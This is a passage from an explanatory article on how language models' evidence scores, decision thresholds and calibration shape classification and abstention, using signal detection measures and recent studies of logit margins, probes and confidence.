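# Calibration and decision thresholds when language models classify text or decline to answer

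## Discrimination, threshold and calibration: three ways a decision can go wrong

People use language models to label reviews as positive or negative, check claims against a source, screen interview transcripts for signs of illness, and decide whether a question should be answered. Each of these tasks ends in a choice between a few options, usually based on a number that measures how far the model's output leans towards one of them. This number is the evidence score, and the value at which the choice changes is the threshold.

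A decision of this kind can fail because the scores do not separate the cases (poor discrimination), or because the threshold is badly placed even though the scores are good. When people read the score as a probability, the decision can also fail because the score does not match how often the model is right (poor calibration). A plain accuracy figure does not distinguish these failures, although their remedies differ.

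For example, Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate interviews with 189 people, varying the prompts and scoring rules to produce 880 "raters". The ratings were compared with participants' own answers to the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire on which a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen. An error here therefore means a disagreement with the questionnaire, which is not a clinical diagnosis. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked the participants almost equally well. When one person who screened positive was compared with one who did not, each model gave the positive person the higher score about 80% of the time. (This share is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.) Yet in a group of 100 people with 30 positives, Qwen would flag 24 people and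 miss 14 of the 30, whereas Mistral would flag 80 and miss 1. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero, which can put people in the right order and still be wrong about who is above a cutoff.

### Where the evidence score comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, then, there is already a graded score before any word appears. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, asked models to judge whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and read the score off like this, where q is the total probability of the tokens that spell each verdict:

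p(YES) = q(YES) / [q(YES) + q(NO)]

If each verdict is a single token, the logit margin m (the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no") is equivalent to p(YES), since p(YES) = 1/(1 + e^−m). A margin of 0 corresponds to 50% and a margin of 3 to about 95%. A model that always prints the more likely verdict therefore uses a threshold of m = 0, which may not be the best threshold for the task.

The printed verdict omits most of the information in the score. Solutions with a p(YES) of 51% and 99% can both get a "yes", in which case the verdicts alone can't be used to rank them. Gulati and Wunder therefore use p(YES), not the verdict, as their baseline. They also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, as another source of scores.

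Multiple-choice questions work much like yes-or-no ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), which compares English with 16 African languages, rescales the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one. It asks each question once for every rotation of the options, so that any bias towards a particular position averages out. For answers several words long, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) averages the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

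Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, but a user can ask the model how confident it is. The number or phrase it gives in reply is its verbal confidence, which depends heavily on how the request is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so a question that drew high confidence in one format often did not in another. Most of the numbers were also near the top of the scale, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher.

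The remaining common method is to repeat the question. Grimbly draws ten answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the output is) and uses the share that agree with the most common answer. This score is coarse because ten draws allow only a handful of values. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore evaluates both verbal confidence and agreement only by how they rank answers, not by their numerical scale. Some newer systems return a confidence score directly instead of text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited several of them and found that a correct answer outranked a wrong one between 80% and 96% of the time.

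### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

The standard way to separate discrimination from the threshold comes from signal detection theory. Its modern form dates from the years after the Second World War, when radar and sonar operators had to pick weak signals out of clutter. According to Acoustics Today (2015), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, including Ted Birdsall, Spike Tanner and W. W. Peterson, did much of the work. Gustav Fechner had already used the underlying idea in 1860, when he treated a sensation as a noisy measurement, so that errors of judgment show how far apart two stimuli are.

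Suppose the task is to say "yes" to positives and "no" to negatives. The hit rate H is the share of positives that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of negatives that get one. From these two rates come two further quantities, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, write as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.841) is 1. The theory assumes that the scores of positives and negatives form two bell curves with the same spread. If they do, d′ is the distance between the two means and c is the distance from their midpoint to the threshold, both in units of the spread. A positive c means a bias toward answering "no".

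In Lin's counts, Qwen has 16 hits among 30 positives and 8 false alarms among 70 negatives, which gives d′ ≈ 1.29 and c ≈ 0.56. Mistral has 29 hits and 51 false alarms, which gives d′ ≈ 1.23 and c ≈ −1.22. The two models separate the participants almost equally well, but their thresholds are nearly two standard deviations apart.

Models with similar balanced accuracy can also make opposite errors when deciding whether to act. On When2Call, which tests whether a model calls an external tool when it should, Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many that do not need it.

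The analyst chooses which response counts as a "yes". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. It also has to handle rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing the rates.

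The theory assumes that a change in the inclination to say "yes" moves c but does not change d′, and *Represented but misread* (2026) found that this held approximately for language models. The assumption that the scores of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out fits less well. In all 42 conditions that Cacioli tested, the scores of correct answers were more spread out. This can distort comparisons between models. For example, Mistral scored higher than Llama-3 on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads (1.97 against 1.39), but its AUROC was lower (0.713 against 0.773). Cacioli warns that the fitted values for Mistral rest on bins with few data points, so the AUROC is the safer guide there.

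AUROC avoids this problem because it does not assume that scores follow bell curves. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting one half. Under the equal-spread assumption it is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two depression raters this formula gives 0.82 and 0.81, close to the values Lin measured. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* (2006) compared measures on human judgments and found the area-based ones to be the most consistent.

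Researchers compute AUROC both for positives against negatives and for right answers against wrong ones, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports how well confidence picks out correct answers, and notes that this is not a diagnostic AUROC. AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, while a user works at one. Gulati and Wunder could not establish a difference in AUROC between the probe and p(YES) for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Yet when a reviewer could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

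### One set of scores, two thresholds

An invented example shows exactly what the threshold does. Positives and negatives are equally common, and their evidence scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. We compare a threshold at 1, midway between the means, with one at −0.5.

| | Threshold at 1 | Threshold at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
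| Hit rate | 0.841 | 0.994 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.159 | 0.691 |
| Accuracy | 0.841 | 0.651 |
| d′ | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0 | −1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Lowering the threshold reduces accuracy by 19 points but doesn't change either measure of discrimination. The verdict changes only for items with scores between −0.5 and 1, which are about 34% of all items. This range contains 15% of the positives, which only the lower threshold classifies correctly, and 53% of the negatives, which it turns into false alarms. At either threshold, an item with a score of 4 gets a "yes" and an item with a score of −2 gets a "no". On a test built only from such clear cases, both thresholds would achieve 100% accuracy.

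So the threshold matters most in the ambiguous range, the band of scores where both classes are common. In the example, the chance that an item with score x is positive is 1/(1 + e^−2(x−1)), which is 50% at x = 1, 12% at x = 0 and 5% at x = −0.5. The range has no sharp edges, but if "common" means that each class makes up at least a tenth of the items at a given score, it runs from −0.1 to 2.1 and holds 52% of all items. The threshold at −0.5 is just below this range, so every item in the range gets a "yes", along with some fairly plain negatives.

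In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe the same overlap as a reason for a classifier to decline to decide, which they call "ambiguity rejection". They point out that more training data will not remove the overlap if the available features do not determine the label. They distinguish this from "novelty rejection", where an item is unlike anything in the training data. The distinction matters because an unfamiliar item can get an extreme score and so fall well outside the ambiguous range.

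The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. If positives make up 10% of the items instead of half, the accuracy-maximising threshold in the example moves from 1 to 1 + ln(9)/2, or about 2.1, where accuracy is 93%. The old threshold of 1 gives 84%, which is worse than the 90% from saying "no" to everything. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the best threshold moves down. Threshold bias is the distance between the threshold in use and the best one for the base rate and the stated severity of each error. It differs from c. At a threshold of 1, c is 0 at both base rates, but threshold bias is zero only when the classes are balanced.

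Base rates also explain some results that look like bad ranking. The verifier in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks generated claims against source documents, and it separates unsupported claims from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.881. At its threshold of 0.50 it catches 86% of the unsupported claims, yet 1,549 of its 2,584 flags are false. Only 1,206 of the 6,921 claims were unsupported, so a false-alarm rate of 27% on the supported claims produces more false flags than correct ones. Whether 0.50 is a bad threshold depends on how much harm a needless repair does compared with a missed false claim.

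### Calibration is a separate property

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

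ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is calculated without bins. Lower is better for both measures.

A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right and reports 30% confidence on every one has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score, so nobody could use the confidence to decide which answers to trust. Grimbly gives this example, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point for any constant confidence equal to the accuracy.

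Another model gets the same 30 answers right, and it assigns 95% confidence to each of those and 85% to each of the 70 wrong ones. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but its ECE is very poor at 0.61. Its Brier score is 0.51, worse than the 0.21 of the model that always gives 30%, even though only the badly calibrated model's confidence scores would let a user pick out the right answers.

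Both patterns occur in practice. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues measured a lower ECE for verbal confidence (0.037) than for agreement among sampled answers (0.070). They then split the Brier score into reliability, which is the calibration error, resolution, which is the extent to which accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and a third part that depends only on overall accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbal confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the base rate of 28%, a milder form of the constant forecast. The reverse pattern appeared in one of the tests in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, where a system named Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. It was far too confident, but its confidence was still usually higher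 for right answers than for wrong ones.

ECE depends on the number of bins. For the probe in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, going from 15 bins to 10 lowered it from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same data. ECE is also an average, so it can hide poor calibration within a group. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a multilingual model with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese commands overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times.

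Calibration and threshold are separate ideas, but one mistake can damage both. If a model in the two-bell-curve example overstates the log-odds of "positive" by 3 on every item, its ranking of the items does not change, but the score at which it reports 50% moves from 1 to −0.5. Answering "yes" above 50% then produces the results in the right-hand column of the table. Fewer than 5% of the items to which the model assigns a 50% probability are actually positive.

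### When an answer is worth the risk

So far the model has had to choose a label. If it may abstain, the threshold applies to its confidence, and the scoring rule determines where that threshold should be. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give one point for a correct answer, take away λ points for a wrong one, and give nothing for abstaining. With confidence p, an answer earns on average

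p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

The expected score from answering is above zero when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Without a penalty, answering is always worthwhile. A penalty of 1 requires confidence above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

The formula assumes that p is a calibrated probability. With a penalty of 3, the model that reports 30% on everything always abstains and scores zero, which is the best possible result when every answer gets the same probability. The model that reports 95% and 85% answers everything and scores 30 − 210 = −180. With a threshold of 90%, it would score +30. Good discrimination is therefore enough if labelled examples are available for choosing the threshold, but using the formula's threshold also requires calibration.

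Underconfidence is also a problem, because it can cause a threshold to withhold correct answers. In the rheumatology study, the model GPT-6 Luna gave probabilities below its actual accuracy. A confidence threshold of 0.90 withheld 37 of its answers in Spanish, of which only three were wrong, and 45 in English, of which only four were wrong.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how the error rate of an optimal recognition system falls as it rejects more items. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller loss r to a rejection, and rejects an item whenever the probability of its likeliest label is below 1 − r. The penalty formula is the same rule on a different scale, with r = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a rejection loss of 0.25. With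 two classes and a rejection loss of 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 80%, answers "negative" when it is below 20%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the probabilities only need to place each item on the correct side of each cut-off.

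Costs are often hard to specify, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) illustrate in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead describe the trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of items that receive an answer, and selective risk, the error rate among those items. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and the risk–coverage curve plots the available trade-offs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). A user can fix the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk.

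In the example with two bell curves and balanced classes, a model that labels everything has a selective risk of 15.9%. If it abstains on items in the ambiguous range, where neither class reaches a probability of 75%, coverage falls to 73% and risk to 8.3%. Raising the requirement to 90% lowers coverage to 48% and risk to 3.7%.

How good these trade-offs are depends on how well the confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. On the image collection ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same network at 60% coverage. One left an error rate of 10%, the other more than 20%. The gap can be wider for language models. On a set of translated exam questions, Grimbly found an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was also lower. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of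 the African-language questions, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Temperature scaling, or any other correction that preserves the order of the confidence values, would not change that share.

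## The view that models rank well and draw the line in the wrong place

If a model already ranks items in the right order, a better threshold can improve its verdicts without retraining, and anyone with labelled examples can estimate one. On this view, many apparent failures of understanding happen because the cut-off is wrong, even though the evidence reaches the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) presents the clearest case, a small model that gives the same answer to 1,200 different questions.

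### A model that says YES to everything

The task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Villuri and colleagues started from 30 patterns of deduction, each 8 to 16 steps long and written out in 20 subject areas. Each of the resulting 600 arguments appears twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with a conclusion that differs by a single change of meaning. Most of the changes (527) reverse a statement, and the rest swap parts of it, such as an application and a module in a claim about both. The model must answer with one word, YES or NO.

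Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answers YES every time, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. Changing the order of the two options in the prompt makes no difference. The model also accepts all 503 false conclusions in a further set that the researchers generated with fixed rules.

The logit margins behind these answers do vary, and they rank valid conclusions above altered ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on layer 18 activations reaches 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 patterns, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pattern, so the probe could not succeed by memorising patterns.

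Most of this information is lost at the last step, because all 1,200 margins are above 0, the threshold for printing YES. Since half of the conclusions are valid, a well-placed threshold would leave about half of the margins on each side. The mean margin is 4.6 standard deviations above 0, a distance that Villuri and colleagues call the offset. When the classes are balanced, the offset is a close proxy for threshold bias.

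Changing one number, the decision threshold, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on 29 patterns and applied it to the thirtieth, again holding out each pattern in turn. The chosen value was about 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only when p(YES) exceeds 95%. The median margin, which can be found without labels, worked equally well as a threshold. An accuracy of 81% is close to the most that any threshold can achieve with these scores. An AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, and if the two classes form bell curves with the same spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2), or about 80%.

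Four worked examples in the prompt have nearly the same effect. In a comparison on 1,120 of the questions, they reduced the offset from 4.64 to 0.01 and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, while AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly recentred scores that the model was already producing, rather than teaching it the task. They also reordered some items, as the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79. Letting the model reason in up to 2,048 tokens before answering helped more, raising accuracy to 90%. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that, so the reasoning must have improved the evidence itself.

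### Three places where a verdict can disappear

The model's last layer produces a vector h, and the margin is a weighted sum of its entries:

m = u · h

Here u is the difference between the output weights for YES and those for NO. The printed answer depends only on the sign of the margin m. Each step can lose information that no later step can restore. When the printed answers are no more accurate than chance, Villuri and colleagues therefore use the AUROCs of the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations.

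| Explanation | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: the threshold is in the wrong place | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that recentres the margins |
| Misalignment: the weights u miss the evidence in the activations | Near 0.5 | High | Only methods with access to the activations |
| Absence: the probe finds no verdict beyond what the margin shows | Low | Low | Neither a new threshold nor internal access |

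"Miscalibration" in this scheme refers to the threshold, whether or not anyone reads the scores as probabilities.

Qwen3-0.6B has a large threshold error and a small amount of misalignment. Valid and altered conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart along the direction u and 2.28 apart along the probe's direction. In Qwen3-4B both distances are 3.74. The gap in AUROC between probe and margin shrinks accordingly, from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. A small gap remains, and on the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, a probe recovered the right verdict 63% of the time.

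When a probe finds the right verdict in a model that answered wrongly, researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, often conclude that the model contains information its answer doesn't reflect. Villuri and colleagues agree that this is true of Qwen3-0.6B, but the figures above show that the logits already contained most of what the probe found, so discovering it didn't require internal access. They want future probing studies to report how well the margin performs on the same items.

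A high AUROC does not prove that the model checked the logic, however, because a false conclusion may sound less plausible than a true one. When the researchers deleted the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 from the conclusion alone, compared with 0.962 with the premises present. When the false conclusions kept the same words but exchanged their roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model's internal state thus reflects both logic and plausibility. A corrected threshold would rely on both, and might do worse on arguments whose valid conclusions sound odd.

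### The threshold moves with the prompt

Villuri and colleagues also tested five models from three families, combining three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two option orders, for a total of 120 configurations. Across the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.93. Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the model ranked the items.

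Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because with balanced classes any model whose margins all lie on one side of 0 scores 50%. The more informative finding is that the models' rankings changed much less between prompts than their answers did. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as AUROC. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy ranged from 87% to 92%, and its AUROC only from 0.954 to 0.968. After the researchers corrected the threshold for each prompt, the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2, so most of that model's apparent sensitivity to wording came from shifts in the threshold.

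A threshold fitted on one prompt may therefore fail on another. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two offsets were similar, but 63% to 75% if they differed by two standard deviations. *Represented but misread* also describes the threshold as depending on both the model and the prompt.

### Errors that a new threshold cannot repair

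The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters, with B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one option order, Qwen3-4B's AUROC was 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each. Moving a threshold cannot reverse a ranking, so accuracy stayed at about 50% after the correction.

A second task removes the plausibility cue. An ant walks across a grid following instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate answer states where it ends up. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other walk, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On walks of four to six steps, its margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the linear probe had 0.581, so there was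 almost no signal to recover. This pattern counts as absence under the scheme. The finding applies only to what a linear probe can detect before the model answers. A model that wrote down each intermediate position might still solve the problem.

On walks of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is wider than on the logic task, so the claim that the logits contain nearly everything is better supported where the model does the task well than where it only partly succeeds. Threshold repair did work on the maze for a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, raising its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

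The 8B model failed on the logic task for a different reason. When it could write freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8%, below the 4B model's 93.2%. Villuri and colleagues report that applying a fitted threshold to the margin raises accuracy to 94.2%. But choosing the likelier of the two words, with the threshold left at 0, gives 94.3%, so the gain comes from ignoring the stray text, and the 8B result is not evidence of a misplaced threshold.

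### Sampling temperature as a threshold manipulation

Psychologists can shift a person's threshold without changing the stimuli, for instance by paying more for hits than they deduct for false alarms. Cacioli's preregistered study of March 2026 tested whether sampling temperature does the same for a language model. Llama-3-8B, in its base and instruction-tuned versions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0, making 168,000 trials in all. Cacioli measured how well the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

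Changing the temperature affected both c and discrimination, whereas a pure change of threshold would have moved only c. For the base Llama model, c went from −2.51 at the lowest temperature to −1.43 at the highest, and AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857. The models' scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones even though their accuracy fell.

The explanation is that temperature changes the answers themselves. A person in a detection experiment sees the same stimulus whatever the payoffs are. A model at a higher temperature picks unlikely tokens more often, so it gives different answers, many of which are wrong and have low scores. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at a low temperature, with an AUROC of 0.75. At a higher temperature, a random 10 of the right answers turn into wrong ones that score below all the right answers that remain. Accuracy drops to 50%.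 Of the 50 wrong answers, the original 40 still rank below a right answer 75% of the time and the 10 new ones always do, so AUROC rises:

(40 × 0.75 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 0.80

The model has not learned anything in the process. It has added some errors that are easy to spot.

Other work suggests that how much temperature affects AUROC depends on the score and the data. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) varied the temperature for Phi-3.5-Mini on 500 mathematics problems. The AUROC of scores averaged over tokens drifted upwards, while that of scores summed over the whole answer stayed between 0.78 and 0.84. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) used verbal confidence instead and found that AUROC typically rises up to a temperature of about 0.7, though the best temperature differs between datasets.

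The same researcher corrected the March results in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), which reanalysed the trials and added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B. The original program for marking answers had a missed-match rate of 30.1%, and the March study assumed that these misses affected all conditions equally. A hand check of 1,200 answers showed that the program had rejected 53% of one model's right answers but 26% of another's. It often failed when the right answer appeared inside a longer sentence, and some models write longer sentences than others. With better labels, Mistral's accuracy at a temperature of 1 rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, while its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792. Mistral had ranked its answers better than the instruction-tuned Llama and now ranked them worse (0.792 against 0.833). The new labels are still imperfect, since 18.4% of the answers that the new program rejects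 are right.

The reanalysis also weakens the temperature result. Cacioli measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that the score removes. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this share hardly changed for three of the four models, and it rose substantially only for the base Llama model as its accuracy fell. The case against treating temperature as a pure threshold control still holds, because accuracy fell in all four models, so their answers changed. It is much less certain that discrimination generally rises with temperature.

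Cacioli's criticism of ECE holds up better. In the March study, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama separated right from wrong answers almost equally well. They differed by only 0.055 on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, but by 0.48 on c. ECE merges these two properties into one number. With the new labels, the two versions' AUROCs are still close, at 0.847 and 0.833. Comparisons with Mistral are less trustworthy because of the marking errors and because some of its March estimates rest on bins with little data.

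The variances are still unequal in the reanalysis, but the direction now differs between models. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, plotting z(H) against z(FA) for every possible threshold gives a straight line. Its slope is the spread of the wrong answers' scores divided by the spread of the right answers' scores. In the March study all the slopes were below 1. In the reanalysis they range from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for the base Llama model, where the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. The new labels did not cause this reversal, since the new method also gives 1.18 for that model with the old labels.

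A slope other than 1 makes the ordinary d′ depend on the threshold. From the corrected values for Mistral, the line is roughly

z(H) = 1.01 + 0.78 × z(FA)

At a false-alarm rate of 50%, d′ is then 1.01, and at 10% it is 1.29, although the scores have not changed. A researcher who measured d′ before and after the false-alarm rate fell would wrongly report better discrimination.

The experiment provides limited evidence about misplaced thresholds. Cacioli notes in the reanalysis that a model answering open questions never makes a yes-or-no decision about its own answer. So c describes a threshold the analyst applies to the scores, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model uses it. Fluent wording also raises the score. In the March study, correct answers taken from the dataset often scored no higher than the model's own wrong answers, because the model had not phrased them. Both versions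 of the work used small models with compressed (quantised) weights. Cacioli argues that compression preserves the order of the scores, but the models' small size is a more serious limitation.

### Larger and newer models

Neither Cacioli nor Villuri and colleagues tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and some of Villuri and colleagues' figures suggest that extreme offsets are a problem of small models. Before post-training, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B has an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, whereas that of Qwen3-4B has an offset of −0.2. In the 8B model, 53% of the margins are above 0, which is close to ideal. However, these results cover a single task, and the experiments with different prompts show that wording can still shift the threshold of a model that otherwise has a good one.

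Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found such a shift in three models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The models checked step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems for errors. After an exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution, a model raised fewer false alarms than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The false-alarm rate fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points with all five wordings in all three models. In each of these 15 cases c moved and no change in d′ was detected, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for c.

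The most direct evidence on frontier models comes from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 models judged whether each of 198 portraits was real or generated. Claude Fable 5 separated real from generated portraits best, with a d′ of 3.41, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties. It caught all 132 generated portraits but also called 23% of the real photographs generated (c = −0.97), so its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, the same as that of the young adults. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, it would have reached about 96%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower d′ (3.13) but the highest balanced accuracy, 92.8%, because its threshold was closer to neutral. Kim and colleagues conclude that the threshold now limits the best models more than discrimination does.

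That conclusion assumes that the two classes have equal spread, which cannot be checked from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates per model. Fable 5's hit rate was exactly 100%, so its d′ also depends on the correction for extreme rates. With five other sets of labelled examples in the prompt, its balanced accuracy averaged 91.9%, which suggests that the original set led to an unusually bad threshold. Someone who fears missed fakes far more than false accusations might still prefer Fable 5's threshold to a neutral one.

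*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks, including telling positive from negative sentences. On that task d′ was above 3, so all three models separated the classes very well. When the prompt warned that one of the two answers was risky, GPT-5 shifted its threshold against that answer in every task, to a c below −0.6 or above 0.6. d′ clearly changed in only 4 of the 27 comparisons across models and tasks. These results show that the threshold can move largely independently of discrimination in much larger models, but not that it was in the wrong place before the warning.

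A bias toward "yes" or "no" in models' printed answers is weaker evidence for this view. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, including a few closed frontier models, on questions such as whether someone who will probably attend a party might attend it. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right or on questions where "no" is right, whichever was lower. Only 9 of the 29 beat chance. A low score can result from a strong preference for one answer or from a failure to understand the question. Qwen3-0.6B would score zero by this measure on the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, despite its AUROC of 0.887.

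To tell poor ranking from a misplaced threshold, researchers need the model's scores. According to Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, many commercial interfaces for frontier models reveal the 20 highest logits, and in the image-and-text models they studied the top two were normally those for "yes" and "no". *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) offers a method for interfaces that hide the logits but let users adjust them. Users subtract log(t/(1 − t)) from the logit for "yes", so that the model answers "yes" only when the unadjusted probability of "yes" is at least t. Subtracting 2.93, for example, would apply the threshold that repaired Qwen3-0.6B. Repeating the question with different values of t shows how the model ranks the items, even though its scores stay hidden. Outsiders can therefore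 test whether a frontier model ranks well but has a misplaced threshold. If the ranking turns out to be poor, only someone with access to the activations can tell misalignment from absence.

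## The view that the evidence is missing or misread

A better threshold helps only when positives tend to score above negatives. If they tend to score below, AUROC is under 0.5 and d′ is negative. For example, if two equally common classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread and d′ is −1, a threshold midway between the means gives 31% accuracy. No threshold gives more than 50%, which a model can reach by answering "yes" to everything. A misplaced threshold cannot have caused the reversal, because it shifts every item toward the same answer by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

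Discrimination at or below chance therefore has to come from the scores themselves. Either the evidence is missing or the answer reflects it incorrectly. Where the answer reverses the evidence, swapping "yes" and "no" would turn 31% into 69%, but only someone who knew in advance which judgments come out reversed could make the swap.

### Human or AI: good probes, reversed answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such reversals. Laubrock asked six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The first of three corpora has 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 61 written by students and the rest by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The second has 103 segments from 14 newspaper articles, and the third has 119 textbook summaries by people, each paired with one by ChatGPT.

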